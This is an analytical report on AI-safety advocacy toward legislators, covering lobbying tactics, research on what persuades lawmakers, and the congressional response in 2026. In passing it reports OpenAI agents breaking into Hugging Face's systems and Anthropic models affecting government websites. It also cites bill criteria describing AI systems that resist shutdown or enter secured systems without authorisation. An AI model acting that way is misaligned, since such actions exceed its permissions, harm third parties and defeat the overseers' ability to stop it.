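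More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had 93 signatories in Westminster in May, so if the two lists mostly overlap, many people who had first asked for regulation went on to ask for a ban. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, which may have persuaded some of them more than any briefing did. Bills like Sobel's rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* (2026) gave this one little chance of getting past its second reading, due on 13 November.

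ControlAI mostly reached legislators outside government. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, though the group also briefed the prime minister's office. By late November Burnham was warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He attributed this view to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing centre. This suggests that ministers can adopt the advocates' concern through their own experts and still reject the advocates' remedy.

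### The same pitch in Washington

ControlAI has worked in the United States since mid-2025, led by Connor Leahy. lgonza reported that the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. In Britain, García Martínez had given 126 of her 140 introductory briefings to legislators themselves. Because most American listeners were staff who had to retell the argument to someone else, the British success rate is weak evidence of how well the American briefings worked. ControlAI hasn't published a figure for how many American offices took action afterwards.

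ControlAI also asks for more in Washington, where it presents its briefings as making the case for a global prohibition on superintelligence. It says it won't support measures that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. It has tried to keep the subject from becoming a left-wing cause. One of its first American job advertisements, *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), described a post focused on Republican members and the national security community.

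By September 2026 ControlAI had a draft bill, which it had shared with offices in both parties. Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the draft would not restrict other AI development for defence and competitiveness. Miotti also argued that AI companies' proposals to slow development would not address the threat. But ControlAI does support some measures short of a ban, including a bipartisan bill allowing regulators to order a dangerous AI system restricted or shut down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

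### Volunteers and their crib sheets

ControlAI's lessons have also reached volunteers who lobby Congress. Alon Torres publishes a one-page crib sheet, *Meeting Cheat Sheet* (2026), and a four-page handout, *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), both made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI, a grassroots campaign to halt development of the most advanced AI.

Torres tells volunteers that staffers are the best people to test new arguments on because they are "candid about what works and what doesn't". The advice comes from García Martínez, whose 140 briefings Torres wrongly describes as congressional. All of them took place in Britain, and only 14 were with staff alone. García Martínez found that staff asked more questions and admitted what they didn't understand, but she also wrote that staffers, like their bosses, won't call a pitch stupid. A volunteer can probably trust a staffer who calls an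 explanation confusing, but should be more careful with one who calls it convincing.

The crib sheet tells volunteers to divide a 30-minute meeting, in order, into introductions (two minutes), who is worried (five), key concepts (seven), solutions (eight), and questions and the ask (eight). A staffer who leaves after 15 minutes will have seen the list of signatories and heard very little about what the visitor wants. García Martínez had time for that order in 45 minutes. The MIT Communication Lab advises beginning with the ask, which suits American meetings better.

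Some of Torres's prepared replies could make a volunteer less credible. In one, Torres claims that experts disagree only about how large the risk is, within a range of 10% to 50%, and that "even the floor is 10%". Some AI researchers put it much lower, and a LessWrong commenter recalled that one of them, Quintin Pope, put it at about 1%. A staffer who has met such a researcher has reason to doubt the other replies too. Torres also argues that a company seeking investment would play down the dangers of its product. This argument is weaker than García Martínez's reply about hype, because investors may be attracted to a technology powerful enough to be dangerous.

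PauseAI US took a more direct approach at its 2026 conference in Washington. It trained volunteers to speak frankly and politely, and scheduled meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty people. Volunteers were to begin by asking offices to say publicly that AI could cause human extinction and to support a global treaty halting development of the most advanced AI. If an office wouldn't go that far, they could ask it to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill.

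A MIRI employee who took part in a personal capacity found the staffers hard to read. Some asked good questions, including when the most dangerous systems might arrive and whether PauseAI worked with the AI companies. One member, a Texas Democrat, had planned to attend but was delayed by a vote and could only say hello. These are modest signs of interest, and the employee thought the follow-up would matter more.

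At the same conference, Leahy told volunteers about a staffer, known for being rude, who had asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that it would obviously be dumb for the United States to pause alone, and that he wanted a negotiated deal like those of the Cold War. The staffer said "huh". This account comes from a volunteer who heard Leahy tell it, and the staffer's response is weak evidence of persuasion. The reply still shows how to answer a hostile question briefly, by conceding the staffer's point and explaining why the proposal already allows for it.

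### Bluntness and moderation

MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), by its president, Nate Soares, makes the general case for directness. He argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so advocates who seem ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invite people to treat the belief as shameful, while those who present it as a serious and widely shared concern get a more serious hearing. By courage, he means naming the danger one actually fears. He grants that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash.

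Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official in late 2024 at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years. Soares doesn't name the official, and he says friends have warned him that politicians may only be saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

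His other evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there was no time. Soares also reports that most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book privately wouldn't endorse it publicly.

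The five endorsements meet ControlAI's test, but the private praise and the dinner conversation don't. Soares was also asking readers to preorder the book, and people who endorse a book don't have to vote on its recommendations.

California's SB 1047, which Soares describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports, passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. One of its drafters, a friend of Soares, thought a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares thought the bill was too timid to make clear why it was needed. Politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance had attacked AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and he argues that annual reports are a suspiciously small remedy for something that might kill everyone. He concedes that the veto fits both views. The friend later said that the book endorsements were "slightly breaking"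 their model of what people in Washington would accept, but still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have been better in 2023.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, made the main objections in the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He agrees that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed. But if an advocate treats a contested claim as obvious, he says, listeners wonder whether the advocate is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they find it harder to disagree openly. He tries to signal which claims he expects listeners to accept easily, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which he expects to be harder, such as that an AI might want to take people's things. Signaling this matters particularly with staff who already suspect that visitors are ideologues.

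Shlegeris also thought the dinner showed which beliefs go over well with officials, but not much about how to express them. He thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see whom it would have won over. He credited the change of mood in Washington almost entirely to improvements in AI.

Soares replied that staffers had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates had helped bring about the change. He recalled thinking that a bill openly about extinction would be less likely to pass but would improve the debate, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. He and Shlegeris therefore largely agree about the bill's chances but disagree about the value of a modest law. Shlegeris thinks SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, while Soares thinks it taught politicians that annual reports could handle the problem.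 Soares also thinks that advocates who talk only about bioweapons use up credibility they will need when they return a year later to warn about extinction. Wasil's longer list of threats avoids part of this criticism because it included loss of control.

How blunt speakers can be while staying honest also depends on what they believe. Another commenter, who puts the risk closer to 25% than 90%, said they couldn't honestly tell people that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying how, because a badly managed halt might make things worse.

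In the same discussion, a PauseAI Global worker said they had expected people recruited over other complaints about AI to come to care about extinction later. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, it got no response, and media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The worker now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does. These efforts were aimed at the public, so they don't show how a congressional office would respond.

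Advocates on both sides of this dispute often fail to distinguish the danger they describe from the measure they request. Green-Lowe got blank stares when someone raised a ban or a pause. ControlAI won its first hundred signatures by describing the danger in the strongest terms and asking the government to keep a promise about regulation. Both results fit the idea that legislators will tolerate a frightening warning more readily than a drastic remedy. Later, 70 MPs and peers did ask for a ban, though by then ControlAI had been working in Parliament for nearly two years.

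## Surveys and field experiments on what moves legislators

ControlAI, the Center for AI Policy and Wasil all judged their pitches by how their own meetings went. None of them tested two versions of a pitch on similar offices. Political scientists have run such comparisons with legislators, mostly on subjects other than AI, and other researchers have surveyed congressional staff about which visitors have influence. Most of these researchers had no stake in whether AI safety advocates look effective.

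### An email to every state legislator

The closest study took place in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 U.S. state legislators. Each email gave some information and invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

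Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, randomly varied the content and theme of the email. Some offices received a story, others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The theme was either technological competition or ethics. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and the competition story was about rivalry between the United States and China. Because Schiff and Schiff assigned the emails at random, a legislator's existing interest in AI can't explain the differences. ControlAI's figure of one in three doesn't come from random assignment, so existing interest could have affected it.

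An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison email, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the comparison group had engaged (an invented figure), the other two groups would have reached 12.8% and 13.4%. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two groups by about one percentage point. The 0.6-point gap between stories and expert information could easily be due to chance, while both gains over the comparison email would be hard to explain that way. Stories therefore did about as well as expert information, with no good reason to think they did better.

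Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, described the stories as "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment measured attention through clicks, not whether anyone changed their mind or supported a bill. A legislator might open the Williams story and conclude that the police had simply been careless, or an aide might have clicked on the legislator's behalf. The comparison email offered only a link to an organisation's website, which is duller than a story, so some of the increase in clicks may reflect a more tempting link.

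The result still has some use for an advocate seeking a first meeting, since a concrete story seems to work as well as a fact sheet. This is consistent with the attention the Sydney story got in Washington. But the experiment's stories were about an arrest that had happened and a rivalry that legislators already recognised. An advocate worried about extinction has to describe something that hasn't happened, and the experiment included no story of that kind.

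Legislators responded to the ethical theme as readily as to the competitive one, whatever their party. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more. So did offices in states that had done little on AI, which suggests that novelty helped. If so, the same emails might do worse now that legislators everywhere have heard a great deal about AI.

### What state legislators wanted done

In December 2021 the two researchers used the same mailing list to invite 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate just under 2%. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that the sample resembled state legislators as a whole, except that Republicans made up 65% of it and 54% of all legislators. Even a sample that matched on party and tenure could be biased, because people who answer a survey about AI probably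 care about AI.

Among those who replied, 65% preferred to start regulating AI straight away rather than wait. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said that the benefits were tremendous and the risks manageable. A legislator could choose the first statement because of biased hiring software without believing that AI could escape human control.

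The parties disagreed over remedies. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less willing to expand the government's own expertise in AI. But 45% of all respondents said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. The Center for AI Policy found a similar pattern when it rewrote its bill for Republicans to make it rely more on private auditors.

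"No significant difference" is a weak finding here, because a sample of about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans could easily miss a gap of less than 18 points or so. The survey can show that the parties disagreed sharply about new government offices, but not that they agreed about risk assessments.

Jacobson and colleagues also traced how four state laws on AI passed. Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that this was speculative. The sponsor then said his main concern was that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. He dropped a requirement that the software be shown to be free of bias and kept one that opened its documentation to the public. The bill passed unanimously.

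In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academic appeared. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academics can make regulation acceptable to both parties. But the bills also differed in subject and strength of opposition, so the academics may have had little effect on the votes. Still, legislators of both parties in the survey ranked academics, on average, second among seven groups worth hearing on AI's ethical and social implications.

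Jacobson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a vague description of the problem may help a first law on AI to pass, because specific harms remind legislators of old party quarrels. This seems to conflict with Representative Lieu's complaint that he couldn't legislate until he knew what harm a law would stop. The Idaho case suggests how both can be true. The sponsor named a problem that nobody in the room had fought over before, and he weakened the law to win votes. An advocate can also describe loss of control as a new problem, but a ban on superintelligence is a much stronger measure than a rule about documents.

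### Constituents and lobbyists

The Congressional Management Foundation, which also trains people who visit congressional offices, has asked staff what would influence an undecided member. In 2004, 99% of staff said in-person visits from constituents would have some or a lot of influence. The share was 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015, according to the foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017).

Staff might say that almost any friendly contact has "some" influence. *We're Doing It Right!*, by RESULTS, a group that trains volunteers to lobby on poverty, reports a poll of more than 250 staff in which 46% said "a lot" and 51% said "some". Slides that the Congressional Management Foundation prepared for a World Wildlife Fund lobbying day give a more useful comparison, with 54% answering "a lot" for a constituent's visit and 7% for a lobbyist's.

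Judging by these numbers, an employee of a national AI safety group who visits alone is probably at a disadvantage. Constituents also have an advantage in getting a meeting. A House scheduler quoted in Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014) said that requests from people in the district take priority over all others. PauseAI's volunteers and the local lobbying groups that one volunteer was trying to start have this advantage, at least in their own districts.

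The foundation's evidence has limits. Roll Call's *Report Shows 'Untapped Power' of Constituent Advocacy* (2017) counts just over 1,200 responses from thirteen surveys over twelve years, or about 90 a survey, and four of the surveys were of citizen advocates, not staff. The American Society of Association Executives, many of whose members run the kind of organisation that sends constituents to Washington, sponsored the 2017 report. Staff also have an obvious reason to say that voters matter more than lobbyists, as they did when AI Safety Camp interviewed ten of them about letters, and those who believe the opposite would probably not say so in a survey.

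The foundation also asked House chiefs of staff about the habits of visiting groups. In Roll Call's *Dos and Don'ts for Successful Fly-Ins* (2013), it first recommended that groups improve the papers they leave behind. The article also warns that members of Congress won't point it out when constituents do something dumb. Wasil reached both conclusions independently ten years later, after dozens of meetings.

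### What senior staff get wrong

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes compared staff's opinions with other evidence in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018). In August 2016 they invited the chief of staff and legislative director in every congressional office to take a survey, and received 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices supplied 54% of the replies but employed only 43% of senior staff.

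Of those who replied, 80% said that constituents' opinions were extremely or very important when they advised their bosses. The researchers also asked them to estimate opinion in their own district or state on gun control, limits on carbon pollution, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and the minimum wage. But their estimates were poor on all five issues when compared with polling data, and they often thought their constituents were more conservative than the polling showed.

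Staffers whose own opinions differed from their constituents' were less accurate in estimating what constituents wanted, perhaps because they assumed that voters agreed with them. Staffers who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups were also less accurate. This does not necessarily mean that the groups misled them, since an office that already leans towards business would both attract more visits from these groups and misjudge its constituents.

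Two experiments in the survey tested the influence of interest groups more directly. In the first, staff saw correspondence from different senders and judged letters from businesses to be more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary constituents. The second was a list experiment, a way of asking about embarrassing behaviour. Respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them, and a randomly chosen group sees one extra statement. If that group's average count is 0.45 higher, about 45% of people must have counted the extra statement. The researchers found that roughly this share of staff had changed their opinion of legislation after a group gave money to their member. With only 101 respondents split between the two versions, the true share could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

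For AI safety advocates, this suggests that a chief of staff who thinks AI risk is silly may assume that voters agree. A national poll would do little to correct this, because the staffer wants to know about one district. A letter from a local employer whose AI system had failed badly might do more, if staff treat business letters about AI the way they treated business correspondence in the experiment, but nobody has checked whether they do. All five policies in the survey were long-running partisan disputes, and in 2016 AI was neither long-running nor clearly partisan.

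*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, uses interviews and a survey of congressional staff to show that offices seek out stakeholders' opinions as well as recording the ones they receive. Green-Lowe counted unprompted requests for his group's view among his better evidence, and he was probably right to, since staff who ask already think the answer might be useful.

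### Trials that tested information and lobbying

Several researchers have randomised what legislators are told about real policies. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which legislators in an unnamed Southern state would receive policy research on pending proposals, then looked for changes in their positions. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, presents the study in its podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* as an optimistic account of lawmakers, in which good information can move them.

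*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, none of which detected an effect of lobbying. A state legislature has about 150 members on average, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about any lobbying group's claim that its meetings changed minds. The contrast with Zelizer's more encouraging 2018 experiment might mean that legislators trust research more than lobbying, although the studies differed in other ways too.

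Stories look less promising when researchers measure support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Childcare is a more familiar subject than AI was in 2021, and legislators who already have an opinion may resist a story aimed at changing it. Together with the Schiffs' emails, this finding suggests that an AI safety advocate's story may get an office's attention but still lose its support.

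The Niskanen Center podcast also describes research on how information spreads between legislators. When a legislator joined a new committee mid-term, their usual cosponsors began voting with them more often on the committee's subjects, apparently because they were following whoever now knew most. This fits García Martínez's report that supporters in Parliament brought in their colleagues, and it makes one well-informed committee member more useful to lobbyists than several polite meetings elsewhere.

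The most encouraging trial in Congress tested a research service and didn't involve lobbying. The service, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, was developed at Pennsylvania State University. It finds out what evidence congressional offices need and matches them with researchers who can supply it. *Federal use of research evidence* (Green, Crowley and Scott, 2019) describes a pilot and a larger randomised trial then under way. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices in the pilot made 79 requests for evidence on children and young people. Max Crowley and colleagues published the trial in 2021, and *Shifting the paradigm* cites it as evidence that the service affected how congressional offices used research in legislation.

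The people who designed the service also evaluated it. More research in a bill doesn't mean that research changed the bill's purpose, because an office can look for studies to support a position it already holds. The effect is also difficult to measure. In *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, Long, Green and colleagues (2020) tried out a new questionnaire on 80 congressional staff, alongside a method of coding bills. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) instead measured state legislators' use of research in public discourse, which outsiders can check.

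The service started with what the office wanted to know, while an AI safety group has usually already reached a conclusion. The Center for AI Policy's offer to review any office's AI bill is the closest to this service of anything advocates have described. Varun Krovi's advice to answer technical questions without pushing a bill is similar. The trial gives both some support, though it can't show that offices would trust a group that also lobbies.

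### Jargon, length and extinction

None of these experiments varied the amount of jargon, the length of an argument or the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and none tested an AI message on congressional staff. The survey of state legislators is nearly five years old and predates ChatGPT, the CAIS statement and the incidents of 2026. Soares and Shlegeris therefore base their differing beliefs on experience and argument, as do Green-Lowe and García Martínez.

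Researchers' wording tests on legislative offices tend to be small. Quorum, which sells lobbying software, describes one in which researchers sent two emails about substance use that were identical except that one had the office's name in the subject line. The open rates were 23% and 21%. Message tests on the general public can't make up for this, because members of the public don't have to brief a boss, worry about a primary opponent or find a committee willing to take the bill.

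Congress may be too small for a precise test of whether blunt pitches work better than moderate ones. Suppose that 25% of offices take some further step, such as asking for a draft bill, after a moderate pitch and 35% do after a blunt one. A researcher would need about 660 offices for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, and Congress has 535 members. A test on the 90 or so offices that ControlAI briefed in its first nine months could reliably detect only a gap of nearly 30 points or more. Staff also talk to each other, so an office given the moderate pitch might hear about the blunt one.

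If Green-Lowe is right that mentioning a pause brings blank stares while proposing audits brings invitations, the difference should be large enough to detect with a few dozen offices in each group. An advocacy group could test this by randomly choosing which proposal to raise before each first meeting, then recording what the office does over the next three months.

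## How Congress responded in 2026 when AI researchers gave the warning

For three years, advocates had told Congress that AI could kill everyone. In September 2026, employees of Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced systems, said the same publicly. If the advocates' manner or their donors had been the main obstacle, Congress should have responded better to people inside the industry. Members paid far more attention, but by early December they had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

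### What members had said by the spring

In *What Washington Says About AGI*, LessWrong user zroe1 (2026) tried in January to establish where every member of Congress stood on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. One AI model searched the web for each member's public statements, and a second scored them on how seriously the member took AGI, how much the member worried about a danger to all of humanity, and how far rivalry with China shaped the member's views. zroe1 then plotted the scores against a measure of each member's ideology.

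The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members, or 28% of Congress. Few of the others in either party took AGI seriously, and ideology made no obvious difference. The parties differed more on the danger to humanity, and most of the highest scorers on that were Democrats. Members of both parties talked about China, and the most conservative were more likely to talk about little else.

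*What Washington Says About AGI* names 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. Ten were Republicans, and the other eleven were ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them. By zroe1's labels, four of the Republicans also worried about safety to some degree, as did ten of the other eleven. The remaining six Republicans worried mainly or only about losing a race with China. Advocates who convince such members that AI will soon be extremely powerful may only strengthen the case for building it faster.

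zroe1 warns that the scores are noisy, and some of the labels rest on very little. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made the list for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which plenty of people who dismiss AGI would also say. Members with no quotations may have opinions that they keep private, like those who praised Soares's book but wouldn't endorse it.

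Two of the quotations are relevant to how to present the risk. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that even a one-in-1,000 chance of the end of humanity was too large to ignore. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, said Congress might want to listen because experts who helped create the technology called it an existential threat. She was already relying on the experts' credentials months before anyone at Anthropic resigned.

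On 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act in time.

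Members also asked about fake pornography, energy use, and whether an AI system might refuse a military order on moral grounds. Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Many were uneasy about Anthropic's recent announcement that it was limiting access to its Mythos model because the model could get past ordinary cybersecurity defenses. Crane asked his question in that setting, five months before the resignation that supposedly got Congress's attention.

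### The week Coxon resigned

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded by asking that a bill called the FRONTIER Act include language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 24 August 2026). He also wanted a committee to mark up the bill in September.

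Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had said in 2024 that his colleagues no longer expected an army of evil robots, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte had also called licensing "the wrong path" in 2024, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. His bill is consistent with that, because a company could release a model without permission unless the secretary stepped in. He may now take the danger more seriously while still opposing licences.

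On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, posted on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had quit to say so and had given up his equity. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

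Within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. On the Wednesday, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman with questions about it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told a daytime television audience, "This is scary stuff." *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, describes the proposals and letters.

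Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency was in place. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence. They include the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down and the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which a staffer with no background in AI could picture after July.

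The ranking Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Advocates' critics often make this complaint, but here a legislator made it about someone who had just left an AI company. The member objected to the prediction and didn't mention Coxon's manner or vocabulary. The member also supported a select committee on AI because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject.

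### Refusals and stalled talks

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, described the main idea as a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

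On Saturday 12 September, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower development or more oversight. That night John Thune, the Republican majority leader, discussed a "path forward" with Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with Cruz. But House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the next day that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules than the people developing the technology, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine or aircraft. Johnson saw the insiders' expertise as a reason for Congress to stand back, so a better-qualified messenger would hardly have changed his mind.

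On the Monday, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. In the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), Beyer thought several bills had enough support to pass and called the problem "very much a leadership issue". Nobody could confirm that support without a vote, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess.

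By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that he was frustrated. The same day, Trump and leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord. Johnson had wanted a meeting between Trump and the companies instead of legislation.

The administration then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. In December the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have board committees review compliance by the end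 of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Suspicion of the insiders

Coxon faced the accusation that had been made repeatedly against the Horizon fellows and Humans First. Cruz and White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that give to liberal causes and warn about AI, some of which have ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich of Innovation Council Action, the pro-industry group that Jordan Schachtel advises, called the push for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz kept negotiating with Klobuchar despite his suspicions, so legislators can doubt a messenger's motives and still be interested in the subject.

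Executives who asked for regulation faced a different accusation, that they wanted rules only their companies could afford. In Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026), a conservative columnist admits to knowing little about AI but has worked in Washington long enough to distrust "industry giants" who beg for regulation. The column cites a former Palantir executive's claim that Anthropic and OpenAI would use regulation to entrench a "duopoly".

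Critics on the left made a similar argument. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called the mood after Coxon's post "mass panic" and said it made good policy harder. They suspected that the companies wanted to slow down because of how fast they were burning through investors' money. They warned that letting the biggest firms coordinate would create a cartel, and wanted the government to use existing laws instead. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future was more willing to separate the warning from its source, telling lawmakers to heed the danger but let independent experts and affected communities shape the response.

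Curi, reporting for Axios on 24 October, found that some lawmakers of both parties and some White House advisers also wished AI executives would talk less. Lawmakers said executives alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought no group was more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei that month to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

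One administration official accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball" because Amodei had attended the September gathering with Trump without mentioning incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. It told Axios that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished its reviews. The complaint was about the timing of the disclosure, and a visitor with far less to disclose could avoid it by raising bad news first.

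Anthropic then shared a draft bill that would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of death or serious injury to over 50 people, or of damage above $1 billion. Critics attacked the figure of 50, although California's law and others use similar ones. Lawyers need a number to know when a power applies, but critics can easily present it as the number of deaths a company will tolerate. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic had broadly opposed such overrides, but said it had done so only in the absence of strict federal rules. One of its senior policy staff nevertheless walked back parts of the bill, and Curi reports growing distrust.

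Axios had raised similar doubts in April, after OpenAI published a paper proposing measures such as tax reform and a four-day working week to prepare for AI's effects. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* concluded that companies could float sweeping ideas that were unlikely to go anywhere and "still claim they warned Washington". Non-profit advocates are less open to that suspicion because they don't sell AI, though a group that asks for a ban it knows Congress won't pass could face the same charge.

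### What became law

In the November midterms, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, starting in January. Congress meanwhile finished a bill on a different AI question, energy permitting and data centres. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026), and Trump signed it on 3 December. Neenan's *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026) reports that Trump praised the bill's bipartisan support.

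The table shows where the main measures stood on 4 December.

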